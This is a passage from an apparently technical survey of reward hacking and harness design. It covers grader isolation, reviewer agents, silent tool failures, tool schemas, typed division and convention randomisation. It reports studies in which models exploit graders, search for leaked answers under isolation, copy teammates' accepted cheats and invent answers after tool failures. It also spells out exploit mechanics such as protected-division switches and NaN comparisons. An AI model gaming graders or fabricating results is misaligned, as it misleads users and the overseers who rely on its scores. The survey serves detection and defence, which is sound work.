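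Every model was tested on the same scenarios, so loopholes alone can't explain the range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent. The model matters too, but its behavior may come partly from the graders used in its training. Fixing a benchmark makes its scores more accurate but doesn't undo what the model has already learned.

### Isolated grading

Isolation keeps the submitted program away from the grader and the answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing all leftover data between tasks and storing the correct answers where the agent can't reach them.

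Gui tested coding models in a locked-down environment with 20 hard problems from large software projects. The models had no network access, and Gui had removed every later version of the code that might contain the solution. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems.

Gui believes the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the study didn't examine their training. The study may also overcount, because its most serious category includes looking through installed software, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. The models still attempted the searches under isolation, though isolation prevented them from succeeding.

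Isolation also doesn't stop a grader from accepting the wrong thing. The list of trains and the unchanged ReLU input would both pass on a perfectly isolated machine. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) deals with some of these cases by running each kernel inside a complete AI system. If the kernel returns an old result, the errors spread through later calculations and the system's accuracy drops.

### Positive evidence of completion

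A grader can treat a submission as failing by default and give credit only for specific evidence of success. For a sorting program, this means checking that the output contains the same items as the input. A test harness can check that the expected number of tests ran, in addition to reading the exit status. The Lean homework grader similarly checked for the finished theorem instead of relying on the absence of errors.

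The evidence a grader accepts has to be hard to produce without doing the task. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a database log, even if the database had never executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this rule raised measured performance by 32.5 percent.

Strict requirements can also reject good work. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks and checks some results by looking for particular elements on live websites. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section broke, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

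Banning suspicious code has the same drawback. *Kevin* reports giving no reward to any kernel that contained Python's error-handling commands, to stop models from falling back on PyTorch. This rule is easy to enforce, but it also rejects kernels that use the commands legitimately.

### Review by a second agent

A second AI agent can read each solution and reject any that exploits the grader. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tried this on a packing puzzle. Each program has to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without any overlap, so that their radii add up to as much as possible.

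The reviewer rejected 7.8 percent of the stronger model's programs in one setup and 16.6 percent in another, but none of the weaker model's. This fits the idea that stronger optimizers find more exploits, although each setup had only two runs. The reviewer, which was the weaker model in every case, may also have missed some exploits.

Without review, the stronger model's highest score was over 10 billion. The circles can't cover more than the square's area of 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers could therefore discard false scores by rejecting anything above 3.

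After they did so, the stronger model's best valid score without review was 2.636, the same as with review in one setup and slightly better in the other. The weaker model did worse with review in both setups. Review uses some of the computing budget, so the search produced fewer programs. Review is probably more useful for problems with no simple limit on the possible score.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that held-back tests added little. In Prasad's study, the two judges agreed well overall but much less on the coin-flip task, where it was harder to say what counted as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on judges by planting loopholes and using software to detect when an agent exploits them. This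 method measures how often agents cheat, but it can't detect exploits that nobody planted.

Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 34 percent of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. A team that uses a reviewer should probably remove rejected solutions from the shared record so that other agents can't copy them.

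## Defaults and quirks in the tools that language models call

Besides scoring a language model's work, a harness connects the model to *tools*, programs it can call to search a database, edit a file or book a flight. A typical call goes as follows:

1. The harness shows the model each tool's name, description and arguments.
2. The model picks a tool and writes a call with values for some of the arguments.
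3. The server that runs the tool fills in default values for the rest.
4. The tool runs and returns a reply.
5. The harness passes the reply to the model, sometimes after shortening it.

Suppose a company has 37 unpaid invoices and a user asks an agent how many there are. The search tool has an optional argument for the number of records to return, which defaults to 10. The agent leaves it out, receives ten invoices and answers "10", and no step produces an error.

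By default, the tool returns at most 10 matching records. An agent that counts the records it receives gets the right total when 10 or fewer match. If every search in training matched at most 10 records, counting always earned full reward, so training never corrected it. The default causes errors only when a later search matches more than 10.

Training can even discourage an agent from checking for further records. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a penalty on long runs subtracts 0.01 for each task in which the agent checks. An agent that always checks gets 0.99 per task, while one that never checks averages 1 − p, where p is the share of training tasks with more than ten matches. Checking gives a higher reward only if p is above 1 percent.

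An agent can also give the same wrong answer because it overlooked a limit stated in the tool's description. A clearer description should help with that, but it may not change a habit that training rewarded. One way to tell the two causes apart is to change the tool, describe the change, and test the model's trained and untrained versions. If the trained version does worse, training probably created the dependence on the old behavior. Without this comparison, it is usually impossible to tell which cause is responsible.

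### Shortened replies

*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a real case much like the invoice example. Its search tools return at most five results. When a search returned five calendar events, the model treated them as the full list and answered from incomplete data. The documentation states the limit, so this looks like a misreading, but a habit from training would produce the same mistake.

When a tool shortens a long reply, agents often don't ask for the rest. In the session logs that *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) reports on, coding agents could request the remaining parts of a shortened reply but never did. The logs can't establish why, and an agent that already has the file it needs has no reason to request more.

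*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested lookups that matched two records, with the second on another page. Agents opened the second record in 855 of 2,880 runs. They acted in 8.4 percent of those runs, compared with 73.9 percent of the others. The agents chose whether to look, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. But all 21 agents with at least five runs of each kind acted less often after opening the second record, so the gap isn't only due to some models being more careful than others.

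Sometimes the harness removes information before the model sees it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined a harness that kept only the first 6,000 characters of a tool's reply. The harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 replies, and every cut left the data malformed. In the shortened replies, one field reached the model in 99.3 percent of calls and another in only 4.7 percent, because the second came later in the reply. One real reply had 128 records and 33,370 characters before the harness cut it. Reading the tool's description more carefully would not have helped the model, because the tool had returned everything.

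### Empty results and ignored filters

An empty reply can mean that nothing matched or that the server didn't understand the request. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four nearly identical searches to a commercial database of people:

| Seniority | Company size | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

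The server reported success every time. It didn't recognize "vice_president", so it returned nobody. It also required a comma in the size range and dropped the filter when it received a hyphen, which is why the last two counts are the same. The dropped filter is harder to notice because the reply is full of plausible records.

Li and colleagues then tried 219 altered values on services from 27 vendors. Bad values failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where only the written description stated the rule, but in none of the 111 cases where the tool's formal definition contained it. This difference is the main argument for strict schemas. However, nearly all the errors in those 111 cases came from an intermediary service that checked requests before passing them on. The result therefore shows what an automatic check can catch, and is little evidence of how the vendors' own servers behave. The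 researchers disclose an affiliation with the company that runs the intermediary service.

Twelve language models also tried these tools on ordinary tasks. One description gave a single example of a department, "executive", but the server accepted at least 17 others. In all 88 attempts at tasks that needed a different department, the models chose a value the server didn't recognize. When a description listed the accepted values in full, this happened in 9 of 178 attempts. The models in the 88 failed attempts had no way to know the right word, so their failures can be explained without a misreading or a habit from training.

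The models rarely recovered. Of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried a second value in 11 and found no records. The agent told the user that nothing matched in 41 percent of these 94 runs and made up a figure in 12 percent. One agent removed the filter and got 42.6 million records for a question about a single department.

Filling in every optional argument can be worse than accepting the defaults, because a model may guess a value that the server ignores or interprets differently. When Li and colleagues showed models all 20 arguments of one tool, two models always supplied a value they couldn't have known, such as the marker for the next page of results, while five others never did.

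A tool description that looks complete but omits an option causes a different error. One car-search tool listed the options for vehicle condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts and got plausible but wrong results.

### Units, time zones and file paths

A number without a unit can be valid and still be misread. A temperature of 20 is mild in Celsius but below freezing in Fahrenheit. Time zones cause the same problem. If a calendar tool assumes London time, a meeting that a New York user wants at 9:00 a.m. will usually be booked for 4:00 a.m. in New York. An agent would never encounter this error in training if the user and the server were always in the same time zone.

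A relative path such as "results.csv" refers to a file in the current folder. Some harnesses remember the current folder between calls, while others start every command from the same folder. An agent trained in the first kind might move to a subfolder in one call and save "results.csv" in the next. In the second kind, the file goes to the starting folder without an error and may overwrite a file with the same name.

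*AgentPerturb* (2026) includes a related change in its test method, switching a documented indexing convention, such as whether a list starts at 0 or 1. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed what a number meant without changing how an agent requested it. A ticket tool returned half the original price in training but a tenth in testing, when its description stated the new rule. Models trained on worked examples tended to go back to the old factor, while those trained by reinforcement learning adapted better. Neither test covers time zones or file paths.

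### Errors that look like data

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) separates failures that a tool reports, such as a timeout, from failures where the tool reports success but returns empty, damaged or otherwise unusable data. This difference explained almost all the variation in how often agents gave answers that their tools hadn't supplied.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice loud and silent faults. The study put one fault into each run of 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. It tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. For silent faults, the software changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

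| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct value | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes report problems that don't exist. Some wrong values may have been undetectable, because a changed price can look reasonable. An instruction to check every result made no clear difference in the two Claude models tested with it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models they were paired with.

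The silent faults had little effect on what the agents did to files and bookings. The final state matched that of a fault-free run 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.3 percent for two fault-free runs. But this measure leaves out what the agents told the user, where a wrong value can do harm without changing any record.

Lv and colleagues provide evidence that training can make agents worse at handling failures. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on tasks that always had a solution, then tested it on tasks where a necessary tool failed and had no substitute. The original model correctly declined to answer in 12.2 percent of cases, but after 200 training steps the rate was 0.3 percent. A version trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged the error and then invented an answer. When tools returned nothing, both training methods made the model progressively less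 able to adapt.

### Renamed and regrouped tools

The same actions can appear to a model in many forms. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on the same 2,748 tasks, using up to 32 versions of one set of tools. The versions all allowed the same actions.

Changing the order of arguments or removing descriptions hardly mattered for most models. Combining all the tools in a subject area into one, with an argument to choose the action, lowered the success rate by a median of 19 percentage points. Requiring several dependent calls for one action often lowered it more, especially for older models. Newer models were also affected, and the success rate of GPT-6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, varied by 32 points across versions of the tools.

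In some of the failures, the model chose the right action but called it by its original name after the researchers had turned it into an option of a larger tool. When they reran the tests and accepted such calls, part of the lost performance returned. None of the nine kinds of change in the study altered a default value, so the results can't show how much that change alone would matter.

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed and reordered arguments, added outdated examples and offered similar but irrelevant tools. Together, these changes made Qwen3.5-9B fail 67 tasks it had previously solved, 22 from a set of 300 and 45 from another set of 200. The irrelevant tools caused most of the failures. In 65 of the 67, the call was invalid or incomplete, which ordinary software could detect.

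*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tested four small models with misspelled, meaningless and swapped tool names, and found that the models relied mainly on names, rather than descriptions, to choose a tool.

### When training creates the dependence

None of these results proves that a model learned to rely on one interface, because a new interface may be harder to use. Lv and colleagues separated the two explanations better by testing the model before and after training. They kept the familiar name of a ticket-price tool, changed its description to forbid using it for ticket prices, and added a correctly described replacement.

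The forbidden tool accounted for 1.6 percent of the model's calls before fine-tuning and 37.9 percent after 200 steps. Both versions of the model saw the same tool description, so misreading it can't alone explain the increase. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy on ordinary tasks from about 29 to 66 percent, but with the changed tools, both versions scored about 21 percent. With further training, the forbidden tool's share of calls fell to about 24 percent.

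*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks with 13 tools, then renamed the tools and grouped them into five. The prompt described the new tools correctly. When the tool descriptions were short, the trained model succeeded in 2.7 percent of tasks, while the untrained model succeeded in 13.5 percent.

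A model trained with a second method had learned to write `Go(receptacle="countertop 1")` but now had to use a tool called `ReceptacleControl`. It sometimes wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which was wrong in both versions. Overall, 81.2 percent of its calls had an invalid format. It had apparently learned a general style of command and no longer followed the current instructions closely enough.

Training with more detailed tool descriptions and extra information at each step reduced the problem. With this training, success fell from 86.9 to 69.6 percent when the tools changed, and 95.7 percent of calls had a valid format. Adding the same help only after training was much less effective. The most detailed setup combined several kinds of help, so the experiment doesn't show which one made the model more adaptable.

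It is also unclear how much the training method matters. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the original tools and tested it on a version that grouped them by class. Fine-tuning on examples lowered success on the grouped version from 66 to 40 percent, but reinforcement learning raised it to 71 percent. Kim's results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always avoid the problem. The two studies used different models and tasks, either of which could account for the difference.

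### Training in one harness and testing in another

Changing the whole harness changes many conventions, including the tools, the reply format and how memory works. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters in the ZeroClaw harness and tested it in two others. Its scores rose by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. A model trained in all three harnesses gained 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex. The first model's smaller gains could mean that it had learned ZeroClaw's quirks, or only that it had not been trained with the other harnesses' tools.

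*Harness-S* (2026) has the same ambiguity. Its Qwen3.5-4B model still outperformed models trained in other ways in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower than in its original harness. The new harnesses may have been harder for any model of that size.

Harnesses also make a large difference for the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar turn-based games. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, in November 2026. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3 percent, according to figures from the test's organizer, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

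ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about an earlier version of the model, explains how the setups differ. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 98.6 percent with the adapted one. At medium effort, the scores were 38.6 and 98.4 percent.

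These scores are strong evidence that the harness matters, but the two features changed together, so the effect of each is unknown. The scores also don't show that the model had learned to depend on an arbitrary convention, because losing earlier reasoning would probably hurt any player in a long game. Testing each feature separately would separate their effects. Finding out whether the model had learned such a dependence would require comparing models trained with and without preserved reasoning.

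## Typed primitives

In the tests of commercial search tools, bad values no longer failed silently when software could check each call against a formal definition. Programming languages do similar checks with *types*, which specify what a piece of code accepts and returns. A function that counts the letters in a text might have the type "text in, whole number out". If code gives this function a date, a program called a *type checker* rejects the code without running it.

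A type checker's result covers every input, as an interval check's does, so it includes rare cases that a test can miss. But ordinary types are too coarse to distinguish 0 from 3, so the checker accepts both 5/0 and 5/3. The designer of a division operation therefore has to decide how it reports failure or give it a more precise type.

### Four ways to report failure

Protected division returns a stand-in number when the divisor is zero. This number is indistinguishable from a real quotient in later steps of the calculation, so an optimizer can use it to construct new functions. For example, if the stand-in is 1, the expression (x − x)/(x − k) acts as a switch that equals 1 at x = k and 0 everywhere else.

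Floating-point arithmetic returns NaN for 0/0. NaN spreads through most later arithmetic, which marks the result as invalid, but a type checker treats it as an ordinary number. A program that searches for a formula typically keeps the best one so far and replaces it when a new one has a smaller error. If the first formula has an error of NaN, no later error counts as smaller, and the search returns the invalid formula. For the same reason, Python's sort function leaves the list 3, NaN, 1 unchanged.

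A policy that can make comparisons can also exploit NaN directly. Let z be (x − x)/(x − k) with ordinary division. The rule "if z < 1, return 0, otherwise return 1" is the same switch, because z is NaN when x = k, and NaN < 1 is false.

An *exception* stops the calculation and passes control to the harness's error-handling code. If there is none, one bad program ends the whole search. If there is a handler, its behavior determines what an optimizer can gain. The DEAP tutorial's handler returns 1, which turns the exception back into a stand-in number. A handler that skips every test case with an error is worse, because a program that solves the six easiest of ten cases and crashes on the other four would score 100 percent.

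A *result type* holds either a value or an error. The type checker rejects code that treats it as a plain number, so the programmer has to unpack it and handle both cases. But whoever unpacks the result can still replace an error with an arbitrary number. Suppose a formula search includes the operation "use a, or b if a failed". Evolution can then produce "use (x − x)/(x − k), or 1 if that failed", which is again a switch that outputs 1 when x = k and 0 otherwise. To prevent this, every operation should pass errors on, and only the scoring code should unpack the final result and give any error the worst score.

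### Strongly typed genetic programming

Genetic programming originally needed closure because crossover could put any piece of a program anywhere. Montana (1994), in *Strongly Typed Genetic Programming*, relaxed this requirement by giving every piece a type. The method, which Montana published in a journal in 1995, works as follows:

1. The user gives a type to each variable, constant and function, and states what type the finished program must return.
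2. To build a program, the algorithm starts at the top and picks a function or variable that returns the required type. It then does the same for each of that function's arguments.
3. Before picking a function, it checks that it can still fill the arguments within the permitted depth.
4. In crossover, it replaces a piece of one parent with a piece of the other that has the same type.
5. In mutation, it replaces a piece with a new one of the same type.

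Functions can also be generic. For example, a single transposition function can turn any m × n matrix into an n × m matrix.

One of Montana's test problems was least-squares regression, which finds the coefficients that best fit a table of data A to a list of results b. The solution is (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. A search that can transpose, invert and multiply can build about 229 million expressions up to five levels deep. If A has 20 rows and 3 columns, only 26 of them have matching dimensions and return three coefficients, and one of those is the solution.

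Montana argued that ignoring types can make a search needlessly long and its results worse on new data. *A methodology for processing problem constraints in genetic programming* (Janikow, 1996) similarly noted that many searches explore redundant or invalid solutions. The count above supports this, but a smaller space isn't always easier to search, because typed crossover has fewer pieces to exchange and can't pass through an invalid program to reach a good one.

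Types don't prevent every failure either. In the regression example, AAᵀ is a square matrix with 20 rows, so the type checker lets a program invert it. But A has only three columns, so AAᵀ never has an inverse. Montana's system traps the error while the program runs and reports it, rather than returning a made-up matrix.

### Grammars and physical units

A grammar is a simple type system. It might include the rule that a condition consists of a number, a comparison sign and another number. A search that builds programs only by following the rules can't put a condition where a number belongs.

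Language models can follow a grammar through *constrained decoding*. Before the model picks each token, software blocks every token that could not lead to a valid text. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports tests of this method on about 100 tasks that asked for data in JSON, a text format made of named fields. In these tests, a general JSON grammar improved results for every model, and a grammar for the specific fields in each task improved them further.

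The benefit depends on how many mistakes the model would otherwise make. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) asked models to write TOML configuration files. Constraining output with a complete grammar raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3 to 48.1 percent for a small model, Gemma-2-2B. The much larger Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 62.5 percent with or without the grammar.

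A grammar can also impose an arbitrary convention. TOML allows an optional space before an equals sign and gives it no meaning. When the researchers removed only that space from the grammar, Qwen3-Coder-Next could still express every file, but its score fell from 62.5 to 1.9 percent, and most of its attempts ran out of time. Forbidding comments did not hurt its score.

Physical units are another type system. Each quantity carries an exponent for every basic unit, so a speed has 1 for meters and −1 for seconds. Multiplication adds exponents, division subtracts them, and addition requires them to match. These rules can greatly narrow a search. If the period of a pendulum depends only on its length L, in meters, and gravity g, in meters per second squared, then a product Lᵃgᵇ has units of time only if a + b = 0 and −2b = 1. The only possibility is √(L/g) multiplied by some constant.

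A unit checker would also have flagged gplearn's cutoff of 0.001, the 1 in the analytic quotient and PhysX's test for small triangles. In each case, the software adds a pure number to a quantity that can have a unit, or compares the two. A designer could satisfy the checker by writing "0.001 meters", but would then have to think about whether a millimeter is a sensible cutoff.

Checking units doesn't catch every mix-up. Torque and energy have the same units, for instance, but adding them is meaningless. A more specific type can separate quantities that a computer stores in the same way. In the quantum theory library that Meiburg and colleagues built in Lean, a type for Hermitian matrices allows addition but not ordinary multiplication, because the product of two Hermitian matrices is not always Hermitian.

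### Division that requires a proof

The most direct way to rule out division by zero is to require, in the type of division, a proof that the denominator isn't zero. According to Meiburg and colleagues, earlier versions of Lean did this. Division took a numerator, a denominator and the proof as inputs, so nobody could write 1/0 and it needed no return value.

This design would have prevented the missing conditions in benchmark problems. A statement that divides by dt² − 1 would not pass the type checker until its author had ruled out dt² = 1.

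If division requires a proof that the denominator isn't zero, that proof becomes part of the expression and makes it harder to rewrite. Suppose a Lean user wants to replace b + b with 2b in a/(b + b). The existing proof is about b + b, so the user has to supply a proof that 2b isn't zero and change the denominator and the proof together. In 1/(1 + 1/x), the outer denominator contains another division with its own proof, so rewriting x affects both proofs.

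Meiburg and colleagues say that Lean's users now generally prefer junk values because of this trouble with rewriting. Lean now requires the proof only for rules that depend on it, such as b/b = 1. This makes calculations easier, but a statement with a missing condition passes the type checker.

A less demanding compromise for formula search would be to track signs with three types: any number, nonnegative number and positive number. The system would accept only positive denominators. A square is nonnegative, and adding 1 makes it positive, so 1/(x² + 1) passes without a written proof. But subtraction can return any number, so the system would reject 1/(x² − x + 1), even though its denominator is never zero. Interval arithmetic can also lead to rejecting safe denominators.

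### Schemas for tool calls

Tools for language models also have typed inputs. A *schema* lists the fields a tool accepts, the type of each field and which ones are required. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode in which constrained decoding forces every call to match the schema. If a booking tool declares the number of passengers as an integer, a model in this mode can't send "two". An *enumeration* limits a field to a fixed list of values, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit".

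A tool with a strict schema can still rely on a default value. In Anthropic's example of a weather tool, the unit is optional. The model sends only the city, so the tool has to use a default unit. Making the field required would prevent this, but the model would then have to guess whenever the user hasn't named a unit.

When a search returns ten of 37 invoices, changing the type of the reply may help more. If every reply must include the total number of matches, an agent no longer has to infer the total from the length of the list.

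Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, describes a coding agent that made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved to another folder. The developers changed the tool to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system, and the model then used them "flawlessly". The article gives no error rates.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) recommends strict data models and clear names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, limits tool replies to 25,000 tokens by default, and the guide recommends adding instructions to any reply that a tool cuts short.

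Independent measurements show that schemas improve the format of calls more reliably than their content. In Verma's tests in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a schema raised the share of correctly formatted calls by Qwen3-8B from 84.5 to 100 percent, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0 to 57.5 percent. Two other models already formatted every call correctly, and the schema didn't change their accuracy. In a separate speed test, generating JSON under a constraint took 5 to 27 percent longer.

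Listing the permitted tool names can have a larger effect, whether good or bad. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* reports that listing them raised one model's success at choosing a tool from 49.5 to 78.1 percent. On another benchmark, where sometimes no tool is suitable, listing them lowered a different model's reliability from 83.6 to 60.9 percent.

The drop can occur even if the list includes "None". Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of starting with "There is no suitable tool", a 10 percent chance of writing "None" and a 20 percent chance of naming a weather tool. The list blocks the first answer because no entry begins with "There". Of the two that remain, the weather tool is twice as likely, so a model that would usually have declined now usually calls it.

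Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured this with three small models. Each request appeared once with a suitable tool and once without one. When the smallest model had to answer in one line in English, the list raised correct tool choices from 16.5 to 43.0 percent but lowered correct refusals from 59.0 to 35.5 percent. In Korean, the same change raised correct refusals from 44.0 to 63.5 percent.

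Much of the improvement in refusals came from making answers readable. Of the 698 failed refusals that the list corrected across all the tests, 545 had originally contained no readable answer. In four of the six combinations of model and language, models refused correctly less often with the list than when they could answer freely and at length, by up to 29.5 percentage points.

A schema can also block tool calls completely. Some models start a call with a special tag, and *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that a JSON grammar can make this tag impossible to write. *FlowMind* (2026) found that forcing small models to answer in JSON stopped them from producing valid function calls.

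### Type-constrained code generation

Code needs more than a grammar, because a program can have perfect syntax and still pass a number to a function that expects text. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a checker for unfinished programs in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. It works in a loop:

1. The model proposes the next token.
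2. The checker tests whether someone could still finish the program without a type error.
3. If not, the checker discards the token and the model proposes another.

For example, the function `parseInt` expects text. If the variable `num` is a number, the checker stops the model from passing it directly but accepts `num.toString()`, which converts it to text.

On two sets of programming problems, the method reduced compilation errors in new programs by 75 and 56 percent. Checking syntax alone could have removed at most 9 and 5 percent of those errors. But the share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, for example from 79.6 to 81.8 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. Generating the typical program took 39 percent longer on one set and 52 percent on the other.

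One of the repaired programs shows how a return type can force a model to invent a convention. The task was to find the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. The model's loop tried every number from n − 1 down to 1, but returned nothing if n was 1 or less. Because the function was declared to return a number, the type checker required another statement, and the model wrote `return 1`. The program now compiles, but for n = 1 the loop has no divisor to find, so the answer is a placeholder. A return type of "number or nothing" would have let the program indicate that it found no divisor.

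The gains also depend on when the checker intervenes. Mündler and colleagues applied the checker only to programs that had failed to compile without it. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program and found that unconstrained models usually wrote more correct code. At the lowest temperature, where a model's choices are least random, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3 percent of one problem set without the checker and 72.3 percent with it.

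The checker doesn't support all of TypeScript. It would have rejected 982 of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints. In one of them, the model called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't. Under the constraint, the model wrote "is" and then had to complete the name of an existing function, so it wrote `isNaN`. The resulting program had valid types but gave wrong answers.

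Biagiola and colleagues then trained two models with a reward of 1 for any program the checker accepted and 0 otherwise. On the first problem set, without constraints during testing, the share of programs that passed the checker rose from 72 to 92 percent, but the share of Gemma-2-2B's programs that were correct fell from 35.7 to 32.8 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to the reward, which favored code with valid types whether or not it worked. The larger model's share of correct programs barely changed without constraints but rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent with them, so the training did help it work within the checker's limits.

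### Valid types and wrong values

A schema can check that a quantity is a whole number, but not that it is the number the customer wanted. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested this with 300 restaurant orders. In two examples, the model's output matches the schema but is wrong. One customer asks for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and the model orders two with avocado. Another says "no dairy" and asks for cheese sauce on the fries, and the model accepts the order instead of rejecting it as unsafe.

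The table shows the results with strict schemas. An unsafe order is one that the model should not have accepted, for example because of an allergy or an item that isn't on the menu.

| Model | Matches the schema | Fully correct | Unsafe order accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

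The scoring was strict enough that a missing default size counted as an error. Schemas did help somewhat. Llama-3.1-8B accepted unsafe orders in 13.3 percent of cases with only written instructions, compared with 8.3 percent under the schema. Li recommends a separate program that checks each order against the menu and the safety rules before the system acts on it.

Enumerations have the same limit. *Brief Is Better* (2026) found that restricting two small models to real function names stopped them from inventing functions, but they still chose the wrong one in 24.5 and 9.5 percent of cases. Free text is even harder to check. When Anthropic launched a web search tool, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries. Every query was valid text, and the developers fixed the problem by improving the tool's description.

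A type can itself introduce an arbitrary convention. Suppose a hotel tool calculates the number of nights by subtracting the arrival day from the departure day, and declares the result a natural number. If an agent books a stay from the 12th to the 15th but swaps the dates, the tool computes 12 − 15. In Lean's natural numbers, the result is 0, so the stay is free, and an agent trained to find cheap rooms could learn to swap the dates. With unsigned 32-bit integers that wrap around, the result is 4,294,967,293 nights. With ordinary integers, it is −3, which the tool could easily reject.

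## Varying the conventions and testing across implementations

Types can't remove every gap. Most physics engines, for example, have to respond somehow when two bodies overlap. But a designer can vary that response between trials so that a policy can't rely on it.

Suppose a policy that does the task as intended scores 0.8 per trial, while an exploit scores 1 under the usual convention and 0 under an alternative. If every trial uses the usual convention, the optimizer favors the exploit. If a coin flip picks the convention for each trial, the exploit averages 0.5 and the optimizer favors the intended policy. Early in training, however, attempts at the intended task might average only 0.3, and the optimizer would still favor the exploit. Scoring each policy by its worst trial would help, because the exploit's worst score is 0.

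### Changing the stand-in value in a formula

The same idea provides a simple test for a finished policy: change one convention, keep everything else fixed and see whether the score moves. With protected division, this formula memorizes the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6):

F(x) = 2(x − x)/(x − 1) + 4(x − x)/(x − 2) + 6(x − x)/(x − 3)

If the stand-in value is 0 instead of 1, F equals 0 everywhere and misses the points by 2, 4 and 6. The table compares F with three other formulas on the same data.

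| Formula | Total error, stand-in 1 | Total error, stand-in 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 12 |
| 2x + 0.05/(x − 2.5) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| F with paired switches | 0 | 0 |

The third formula passes the test because its pole at 2.5 lies between the training points.

The last formula also passes, although it memorizes the data just as F does. It replaces each switch with

(x − x)/(x − k) + 1 − (x − k)/(x − k)

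At x = k, both fractions return the same stand-in value, so they cancel and leave 1. Everywhere else the result is 0 + 1 − 1, or 0. This switch works for any fixed stand-in value, so picking a new value for each trial wouldn't stop it either. Returning a new random number for every division would stop it, because the fractions would no longer cancel. A more reliable test is to count how often a formula triggers the stand-in value. The paired switches trigger it twice at every training point.

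A changed score also doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting the convention. The formula x/x + 2x is a clumsy way to write 1 + 2x. If the data includes x = 0, changing the stand-in value for 0/0 from 1 to 0 adds an error at that point, even though the formula has captured the right pattern.

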